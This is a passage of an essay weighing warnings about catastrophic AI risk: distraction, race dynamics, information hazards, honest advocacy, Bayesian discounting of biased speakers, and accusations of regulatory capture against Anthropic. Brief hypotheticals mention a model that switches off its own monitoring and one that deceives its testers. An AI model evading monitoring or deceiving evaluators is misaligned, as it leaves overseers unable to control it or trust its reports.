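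The evidence about politicians is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the vetoed bill as an example of talk of catastrophe shaping policy, and report critics' complaint that such proposals have shifted American debate towards speculative threats. Both could be right. The veto shows that the governor wasn't preoccupied with extinction, but legislators had already spent months on the bill.

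Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. But critics can say that interest would have grown faster without that talk. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that if society has a fixed amount of attention for the effects of AI, more for extinction means less for bias and fraud. But alarm about extinction may also increase the total, which could leave more attention for present harms.

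Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms and 20 on catastrophic risks, and a warning then raises the share spent on catastrophic risks to 40%. If the total stays at 100 hours, present harms get 20 fewer hours than before. If the total rises to 150, they get 90 hours, 10 more than before. They get the same 80 hours if the total rises to about 133. So we can't tell from the share alone whether the warning increased or reduced the time spent on present harms.

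Häggström, who says he sympathizes mainly with the safety side, reports that attention and funding for work on present harms rose substantially in the rest of 2023, though too much else was going on to say why. He thinks it is premature to be sure that warnings about AI risk hurt that work. He also thinks the merits of the complaint that they do depend on whether the danger is real. Any time spent on an imaginary danger is wasted, but a real one may justify taking some time from other problems.

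### Price's reply to Nature

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accuses Nature's editors of forgetting that the greater the possible loss, the less likely a danger has to be before it should be taken seriously. He compares them to the officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price estimates the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight at about 1 in 10 million, and suggests this as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everybody.

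He also asks why we can't care about both kinds of danger. Governments will have to regulate for both, and decisions made now may limit what they can do later.

Price is right that the editors needed good evidence to dismiss the danger, and that they couldn't get it by pointing to more immediate problems. But his rule is only a test of when a danger deserves to be taken seriously, and many dangers pass it, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A minister therefore can't use it to decide how to divide her week. For that, she needs to know how likely each danger is and how much an extra hour of her time would reduce it.

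Richards and colleagues compare arguments like Price's to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says the probabilities people give for AI risk are far from tiny. So they disagree about attention largely because they disagree about the size of the risk.

### What happens when people read the warnings

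Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic.

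In the last experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely within ten years. Reading about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't lower their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18 points.

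One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, well within what chance would produce. The second experiment's result may therefore have been a fluke, though the experiments don't rule out a small effect. Häggström mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with present harms.

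These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers stop caring about deepfakes. They provide much less evidence about Richards and colleagues' worry, because a participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, while a committee with time for ten hearings has to leave something out. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of campaigning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

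Researchers could test that by comparing legislative calendars and grant records before and after a burst of publicity about extinction. They would also need to estimate what legislators and funders would have done without the publicity, perhaps by comparing countries where it was heavy with countries where it was light.

### Warnings and races

The claim that warnings start races needs different evidence, because it is about what a few powerful people do. There is some evidence of this among AI companies. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men helped found OpenAI that December. In 2021 several people left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started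 Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Altman later wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the 2000s, had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, but he had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding. Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT doesn't rebut this evidence, because both companies predate ChatGPT.

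Sincere fear of AI can start a race if each competitor thinks it is the careful one. If two companies each estimate a 20% risk of catastrophe if the other builds very powerful AI first, and a 12% risk if it does so itself, each has a reason to hurry. But if they hurry by skipping tests, and this raises the risk to 30% whoever wins, their efforts to reduce the danger will have increased it.

It is much harder to say how much the warnings sped up AI development overall. Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and the commercial rewards would have attracted others eventually. Without the warnings, the companies might have started later and with fewer people working on safety.

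For governments, a historical comparison is more informative than anything yet known about AI. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. The letter helped start the American effort that built the bomb, while Germany never came close to building one. However, Einstein was warning about a rival getting a powerful weapon, not about a weapon that would turn on its builders.

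Warnings about AI usually combine two claims, that the technology will be extremely powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. A government that believes only the first has a strong reason to race to build it, while one that believes both has little reason to want to win, since it could lose everything by winning. A forecaster who worries about encouraging a race could therefore spend less time on how powerful the systems will be and more on why nobody yet knows how to control them. That might work better than silence, because companies selling AI will keep telling governments how powerful it is whether or not the forecaster speaks.

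### The puppies and the vaccine

Jessica Taylor's dialogue about a puppy charity becomes an argument about when the bad effects of saying something justify keeping quiet. Carter has said publicly that the charity saved far fewer puppies than it claimed, and Quinn objects that people will now give less and more puppies will drown.

Carter replies that Quinn has counted only one effect of publishing the figures. Donors might give to a better charity, and charities in general might become more honest. Quinn also assumes that this charity is a good one, which Carter's figures call into question. Whether publishing them is harmful is itself a question of fact, and the two can't answer it if Quinn may stop the inquiry at any point by saying that the next fact would be harmful too. They eventually agree that consequences should shape general norms about what people say, such as a norm that protects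 the privacy of other people's sex lives, but that nobody should cite consequences as an objection to a single statement in the middle of an argument. People may still decide for themselves not to say something.

The listener faces the same circularity. If he uses his own low estimate of the danger to argue that the forecaster's evidence should stay private, nobody else can use that evidence to check whether his estimate is wrong.

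In *Appeals to Consequences*, Jeff Kaufman objects that Taylor chose too easy a case, since exposing the charity would do good on the whole. He offers a harder case, in which a vaccine researcher must decide whether to speak publicly when careless publicity could cause deaths. Kaufman thinks we should talk freely with friends and colleagues, who share enough context to understand us, and take more care with wide audiences. Between these two cases, he says most people can write what they like in public as long as they make it "sufficiently verbose, boring, or informal".

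His advice suits new findings better than familiar forecasts. If a researcher discovers that a widely used model can switch off its own monitoring, she might tell the developer and a few other laboratories before telling a newspaper. But newspapers have already printed estimates of 10%, so telling only colleagues is no longer possible.

Kaufman leaves the decision to the researcher's judgement, and a researcher with a stake in the outcome may judge badly. Computer security has a norm that helps with this, under which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The norm exists because of the consequences of publishing, as Taylor wanted, but the maker can't use it to argue that a particular flaw would be too embarrassing to reveal.

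### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) named the general problem and defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, or from drawing attention to something already public. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's ally, wrote that he and his associates had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

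By this definition, anyone who calls the 10% forecast an information hazard is treating it as true or possibly true. The forecast contains no instructions, so they can at most object that it attracts reckless people by drawing attention to AI's power, and that objection is weaker now than it was in 2005.

Publishing dangerous details is different from warning about a risk. Swoboda and colleagues mention researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. Governments need to know that this is possible, but they don't need a public list of the molecules. In most cases like this, a researcher can publish the warning without the details.

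Silence can also reveal information. In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing on fission. A French group refused, but by 1940 American journals were withholding such papers. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. If AI companies stopped reporting a certain kind of test result, their rivals might draw conclusions from that too.

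### Candour and effectiveness

Forecasters who decide to speak must still choose how, a problem the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said that he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, with all the doubts and caveats, but that as human beings who wanted to prevent a disaster they also needed public support, which meant getting media coverage by offering frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

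Critics often quoted the passage without that last sentence, as proof that climate scientists approved of exaggeration, and Schneider protested for years. He later advised scientists to look for metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, and to have longer articles and books ready for anyone who wanted the caveats. His original wording was still unfortunate, because it described honesty as something to be partly traded away. A scientist can leave out details for lack of time without misleading anyone, but if she hides a doubt because it would weaken support for a policy, her audience will be more confident than she is.

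People who campaign for AI safety are often tempted to understate their fears. An advocate who fears extinction may talk to legislators only about fraud and cyber attacks, because she expects them to laugh at anything bigger. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, attacked this habit in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people should say what they believe about the danger, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. He says listeners will treat a fear as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He adds that nobody needs to present the worry as fringe when Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it.

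Soares believes that building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but his advice applies equally to someone who puts the chance at 10%. She should say 10%, without raising the figure to match his or lowering it to reassure a senator.

Advocates who prefer a milder message have several replies. Many of them are less pessimistic than Soares, so a milder message reflects what they believe. A specialist in biological weapons can testify about those weapons without volunteering an opinion on superintelligence. Some also fear that a demand to halt AI development will lead legislators to associate every safety bill with it, including modest ones that might otherwise pass. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction very unlikely, similarly worry that using such an emotive issue to interest people in AI safety may backfire.

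Nobody has good evidence about whether a blunt or a cautious approach works better. Soares relies largely on anecdotes, and people who agree to meet him may be unusually open to his views. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took existential risks somewhat more seriously after reading about them, which mildly supports his side. But the experiments didn't test whether legislators trust a blunt campaigner more than a cautious one.

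Softening the message can also leave legislators thinking that the danger from AI is mostly fraud. They may then pass a law that is about right for fraud but far too weak for what worries the advocate. If they later discover her real estimate of the risk, they may wonder what else she has kept from them.

An advocate can avoid this by stating her own view and then supporting a more modest policy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in an October 2023 essay. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would immediately pause development of the most powerful AI. Since it wasn't, he supported a more limited approach, in which companies commit to testing their systems and to stopping if they can't make them safe. A legislator who read the essay would have known both what he was asking for and how worried he was.

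## How far a speaker's policy aims should lower trust

A legislator who knew that Karnofsky wanted an immediate pause might have wondered how far to trust his claims about the danger. The listener has the same doubt about the forecaster, because he thinks her campaign for licensing explains her 10% estimate.

### Motives and mistakes

If he means that the 10% must be wrong because she wants licensing, he is making a mistake that logicians call a circumstantial ad hominem, which is rejecting a claim because of the speaker's interests or situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies are self-serving, but they may still be sound.

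In the closely related genetic fallacy, someone rejects a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but benzene molecules are rings. Similarly, someone who first worried about AI after watching *The Terminator* may have found better reasons since.

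Some philosophers think that people rarely make these mistakes outside textbooks. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes a 2005 talk in which a Canadian climate scientist used a slide to claim that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, he said that the critics weren't motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such remarks usually serve as a warning to scrutinise an argument carefully, and the scientist agreed enthusiastically. Since Hitchcock had supplied the answer, the agreement doesn't prove much about what the scientist originally meant. But the warning is sensible, and careful scrutiny may still show that the critics are right.

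Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains where such a warning applies. We often accept a premise only because the speaker says it is true, and we may reasonably refuse to if she has a vested interest. Bondy doubts that her interest could ever discredit the step from her premises to her conclusion. Suppose the forecaster says that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials, and that a catastrophe is therefore 10% likely. The listener may want to see the records before he believes the 3% figure. But her campaigning is irrelevant to whether that figure supports her 10% estimate, which he has to judge by thinking about AI.

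He may find it hard to limit his distrust in this way. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make an irrelevant attack on a speaker seem effective even to people who recognise it is irrelevant.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much difference a speaker's motive should make. In this example, the risk counts as high if the chance of catastrophe without new controls is at least 10%. A listener starts with a 5% credence that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 19.

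He first hears from a neutral expert, who has no policy to promote but is sometimes wrong. She gives a warning 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is not. Her warning is therefore four times as likely if the risk is high, so his odds rise to 4 to 19 and his credence to about 17%.

An advocate of licensing, by contrast, would warn him 95% of the time if the risk is high and 80% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio for her warning is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so hearing it raises his credence only to about 6%.

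| What he hears | How likely if the risk is high | How likely if it is not | His credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert warns | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Advocate warns | 95% | 80% | 6% |
| Advocate says the risk is low | 5% | 20% | 1.3% |

The advocate's bias pulls the likelihood ratio of her warning towards 1. If she would have warned him whatever she knew, the ratio would be exactly 1 and his credence that the risk is high would stay at 5%. Her warning could lower that credence only if she were less likely to give it when the risk was high, and wanting licensing gives her no reason to behave like that. So distrust alone gives him no reason to think AI is safer than he did before she spoke.

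If only campaigners are worried about a risk, that can be a fair reason to think there isn't much to worry about, provided neutral experts have looked into it and raised no concerns. If no neutral expert has looked, their silence is not evidence about the risk.

In the last row of the table, the same advocate concedes that the risk is low. She is four times as likely to say this if the risk really is low, so the listener's credence that it is high falls from 5% to about 1.3%. Reassurance from the neutral expert would have the same effect, because she is also four times as likely to give it when the risk is low. An advocate's policy aims therefore weaken only the evidence she gives in favour of her cause.

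Before she speaks, the listener should expect roughly an 81% chance of a warning and a 19% chance of a concession. A warning would raise his credence a little and a concession would lower it a lot, leaving it at 5% on average. Even if he ignores her warnings because she is an advocate, he should pay attention to her concessions.

He may not know which kind of speaker she is. If he thinks she is equally likely to be like the neutral expert or the advocate, her warning raises his credence to about 8%. It also raises his credence that she is biased from 50% to about 78%, because he thought the risk was probably low, and biased speakers are far more likely than neutral ones to warn when it is low. So someone who starts out nearly certain that AI is safe will tend to conclude, with some justification, that people who disagree are biased. But he already allowed for this suspicion in reaching 8%,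 so if he lowers the figure further because she now seems biased, he counts the suspicion twice.

The most important figure in the calculation is the 80% chance that the advocate would warn people even if the risk were low. The listener can't look this figure up, but he can ask whether she has ever said that a feared technology was safe, or given up an alarming argument when somebody refuted it.

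### Which came first

Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is high has a reason to want something done about it. If a forecaster studied AI, put the risk at 10%, and only then began to campaign, her campaigning resulted from her estimate and is no reason to discount it. Similarly, a lung specialist who campaigns against smoking after years of treating smokers is no less reliable about lung disease.

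Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* compares two people who write about which of two sealed boxes, both for sale, contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the outward signs that suggest which box it is, adds them up, and writes at the bottom of a page that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. A clever arguer, hired by the owner of one box, writes his conclusion at the bottom first and then fills the page above with signs that favour it. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's figure but not the arguer's conclusion, which depends only on which owner paid him more.

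The forecaster resembles the arguer if she believes the 10% estimate because she advocates licensing. She may have accepted the figure because it helped an older campaign against technology companies. Or a campaign group may have hired her to speak about a danger she had never studied, and she came to believe what she said. The listener should discount her estimate in either case, even if she is sincere.

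Many advocates' beliefs about AI risk probably rest partly on evidence and partly on their commitment to a policy. A researcher might begin to campaign because of what she found, and five years later depend on the campaign for her salary and most of her friends. A listener could then trust the risk estimate she published before she joined, but be more sceptical when she says that nothing since has changed her mind. If she has lowered her estimate whenever reassuring evidence appeared, that is a good sign that she still follows the evidence.

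Hearing only from advocates can mislead people even if every advocate reached their view honestly. Suppose 100 researchers study AI risk independently, 20 conclude that the risk is high, and only those 20 campaign about it. Someone who hears only from them will think researchers agree. That person needs to find out what the other 80 think, but has no reason to accuse the 20 of bias. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they argue that who goes into AI research affects whose opinions a survey collects.

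### Counting speakers

The listener might give more weight to a warning if many people repeat it. If a second neutral expert independently reached the same view, the two warnings together would raise his confidence in it from 5% to about 46%. A third such expert would raise it to about 77%, and ten would make him almost certain.

But if nine of the ten had adopted the first expert's opinion, he should stop at 17%, because the other nine would have warned him whenever she did. An open letter with a thousand signatures may likewise contain far fewer than a thousand separate judgements. People who worry about AI often read the same essays and go to the same conferences as one another, and the same is true of people who think the worry is absurd.

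Most groups of experts fall somewhere between these extremes. A student who learned an argument from her teacher still adds some evidence if she checked it and would have reported a flaw. She adds less if students who find flaws tend to leave the field, since the listener then hears mostly from those who agreed. Experts who have never met can also all be wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the same faulty experiment. The listener should therefore ask what each additional speaker would have said if the first had been wrong.

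Warnings from ten independent advocates of the kind in the table would together raise his credence to about 23%, only slightly more than a warning from one neutral expert would.

### When talk costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much someone can communicate when she wants a different outcome than her audience does. A sender knows something a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on what she tells him. Economists call this "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by saying one thing rather than another and the receiver can't check whether it's true.

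Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100. Parliament wants rules whose strictness matches the danger, but its adviser wants them 10 points stricter. If parliament believed any number she gave, she would say 40 when the danger was 30. Once parliament started subtracting 10, she would add more, and soon parliament could learn nothing from her numbers.

She can still communicate in vaguer terms. If "low" means below 30 and "high" means above 30, parliament will set strictness at the average of the range she reports, either 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, she wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from both options, so she has no preference between them. Below 30 she prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 the result of saying "high", so she has no reason to lie and parliament can believe her.

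If she wanted rules only 2 points stricter than parliament did, she could truthfully distinguish five ranges of danger, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. The lowest ranges are the narrowest, so parliament would learn the level of danger most precisely when she said it was small. If she wanted rules 25 or more points stricter, parliament should believe nothing she said about the danger.

The right discount therefore depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A legislator who dreads a catastrophe as much as the adviser does can take her at her word, because she has no reason to mislead him. A legislator who worries much more than she does about small developers has to treat the same statement more carefully. The adviser also loses when her statements are less trusted. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, both sides would prefer, before she learns how great the danger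 is, that her reports distinguish as many levels of danger as possible.

In this example parliament knows exactly how strict the adviser wants the rules to be, and she feels no discomfort about lying. Real advisers often do, and they may lose their jobs if caught. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel of communication in which misreporting carries a penalty. For example, a doctor risks more by signing a false medical certificate than by making a false casual remark at a party.

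An action can also be a costly signal. A researcher who resigns from a well-paid job at an AI company because she thinks its work is dangerous gives up something that someone only pretending to worry would probably keep. If 20% of researchers who sincerely believed the work was dangerous would resign, but only 1% of those pretending would, her resignation multiplies the odds that she is sincere by 20. The signal is weaker if a campaign group has already offered her the same salary. However much money she gives up, resigning shows only that she believes what she says.

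### Two kinds of bias

Psychologists distinguish between a speaker who doesn't mean what she says and one who means it but has a one-sided view. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken based on this distinction. Participants read about a lawyer running for mayor of a small town whose main industry was polluting a river. He wanted the company to make expensive changes. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental or business interests. Others learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to an audience of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

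A lawyer with an environmental past might have a *knowledge bias*, because his experience had given him a distorted picture, while a lawyer addressing environmentalists might have a *reporting bias*, an unwillingness to say what he really thought. Participants judged the lawyer with the environmental past sincere, but still found him less persuasive than a speaker whose background would have led them to expect the opposite view.

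Wood connects this with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker's background or audience could explain what he says, people are less likely to think the facts explain it. If he says the opposite of what they would expect from his background or audience, they are more likely to think the facts explain it. These principles closely match the calculation above, in which an advocate's warning counted for little and her concession for a lot.

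Wanting a policy can produce reporting bias or knowledge bias. An advocate with reporting bias might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 3% but say 10% because it sounds more urgent. One with knowledge bias might spend her days collecting alarming test results for a campaign, rarely see a reassuring one, and honestly arrive at 10%. A listener could detect the first bias by finding out what the advocate tells her friends or an audience that dislikes regulation. The second advocate says 10% to everyone, so the listener would have to find out what evidence she hasn't seen. Giving up a good job suggests that a speaker believes what she says, which helps to rule out reporting bias but not knowledge bias.

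### When the speaker shows her evidence

A listener who can judge an argument has less need to judge the speaker. In Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90% likely to be true. He gives an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old delinquent a 10% chance. This is reasonable, because a famous geologist probably has good grounds for his claim. But if both speakers explained their reasons in full and Arthur could follow every step, he would learn very little more from their reputations.

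If a forecaster who campaigns for licensing publishes an argument that a listener can check completely, he should give it as much weight as if a neutral expert had written it. In practice he can rarely check everything. He may have to trust that she described an experiment accurately and that other specialists haven't found a flaw, so her honesty and competence still matter to some extent.

Yudkowsky's rule also requires Arthur to have all the relevant evidence, and an advocate may leave some out. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* returns to the clever arguer, who now must say only true things but can choose which ones to say. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, begins with everyday examples, such as a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's low lifetime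 cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder what other charts the salesman has.

If the customer knows that every furnace has a chart, he can assume that any missing charts are unflattering. The salesman then does better to show every chart except the worst, and he gains nothing by hiding that one, because the customer already assumes the worst about it. But if the customer doesn't know which charts exist, the salesman can hide a bad one and let the customer think nobody ever made it.

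A worked example shows how much the selection can matter. An advocate has the results of 20 separate safety tests of an AI model and shows a listener five that the model failed. A dangerous model has a 50% chance of failing each test, and a safe one has a 20% chance. Before seeing the results, the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous.

| How she came to show these five failures | Likelihood ratio | His credence afterwards |
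|---|---|---|
| She picked five tests at random, and the model had failed them all | 98 | 84% |
| She looked for failures, found at least five, and showed five | 2.7 | 12% |
| She showed every failure there was | 0.085 | 0.4% |

The five test reports are identical in all three cases. In the last, the listener can work out that the model passed the other 15 tests, which is much more likely for a safe model. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* explains that a weak argument from someone who would have used a stronger one if she had one can be evidence against her conclusion. This is an exception to the rule that an advocate's warning can't lower the listener's credence, but the evidence that lowers it is the 15 passed tests, and her motive only helps him infer them. If he doesn't know how many tests there were, he can't infer this and should ask.

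Evidence selected by an advocate is usually still worth something. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) points out that it is normally harder to make a convincing case for a false claim than for a true one. If an advocate with plenty of time and money can produce only a feeble case, that is some evidence against the claim. If clever people can easily convince a listener of anything, he should worry about his own standards.

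An advocate of licensing has every reason to mention the tests that AI systems fail, so it helps to also hear from an opponent, who has every reason to mention the ones they pass. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) finds that voters can benefit when campaigners choose what to tell them, depending partly on how wary the voters are and how much the campaigners compete. But competition won't help much if only one side can afford to run tests.

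### Campaigners against regulation

Suppose a campaigner against licensing tells the listener that the risk is low. He would say this 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A listener who thought there was a 5% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 4.2%. If the listener has already heard the advocate's warning, the two statements cancel exactly and the listener's estimate returns to 5%.

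If he instead discounted only the advocate and treated the opponent as a neutral expert, the warning and the reassurance together would take him from 5% to about 1.5%. He would think AI was less than a third as dangerous as before, purely because he had been suspicious of one campaigner and not the other.

It also matters whether a speaker's view of the risk led to his policy view or the other way round. If an economist opposes licensing because he studied AI and concluded that the danger was small, his opposition is no reason to distrust him. There is more reason for distrust if he has opposed regulation all his life and picked the most reassuring estimate he could find. If he and nine colleagues at the same institute all rely on one sceptical essay, the listener has heard roughly one opinion. If he shows five tests that a model passed, the listener should ask how many it failed.

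An opponent of licensing who says the risk is high deserves the same attention as an advocate who says it is low. On these figures, the opponent gives this warning 20% of the time if the risk is high and 5% of the time if it is not, so it raises the listener's credence from 5% to 17%, as much as the neutral expert's warning did. Because the listener dreads licensing, his friends would learn more from him than from another campaigner for licensing if he examined the evidence and told them the forecaster was right.

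## The charge that AI warnings serve those who make them

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He had good reason to expect that accusation, because critics have said for years that warnings about AI benefit the people who give them. Critics mean at least four different things by this charge.

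Some think the warnings are marketing. A product that could wipe out humanity must be very powerful, so talk of danger might attract customers and investors. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy, "at least in part". In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford makes the milder point that people often make predictions to get attention, which AI companies have certainly got.

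Others suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to benefit themselves. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made this charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated spying campaign. He told an alarmed US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and hoped to regulate openly released models out of existence. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released such models.

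In an essay for Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball blames an ideology. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), Mark O'Connell recalls meeting the small group around the philosopher Nick Bostrom while researching a book. He thought their rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to a kind of madness.

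Finally, some critics point to money. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to bring in laws for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded much of the research on AI safety, mostly with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that he would prefer an immediate pause, has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025.

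Different evidence would count against each charge:

| Charge | Must the speakers be insincere? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | No, but critics usually imply it | They say the same in private, or when it costs them money |
| Regulatory capture | No | The rules they want burden them more than their rivals |
| Ideology | No, it assumes they are sincere | People outside their circle reach the same view independently |
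| Funding networks | No | People the network doesn't pay are as worried |

### Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

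Anthropic had opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. It was also the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law that requires leading developers to be more open about safety. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is weak support for the claim that such laws crush startups. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies.

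The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports Baker's claim that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called the claim nonsense, and Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't denied it himself. Amodei did answer the charge of regulatory capture, saying Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training.

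Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That is about 0.03% of the $33.2 billion in revenue Anthropic had in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A startup with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of it. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would spare the startup, and a company just above that threshold would pay about 2% of its revenue.

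Amodei therefore answers the charge well in the case of startups, but less well in the case of companies that are big enough to be covered yet much poorer than Anthropic. A duty to monitor users could also be impossible to meet for developers who release models for anyone to download, since they can't see how people use them. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models, but whether a law does so depends on its wording. He also wants stricter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whatever their size.

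Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. Almost any regulation gives large firms some advantage of this kind, so the advantage alone doesn't show that it was their reason for asking for the regulation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The capture charge is most convincing when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in shops. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even meet, and politicians could please both while talking only about morality.

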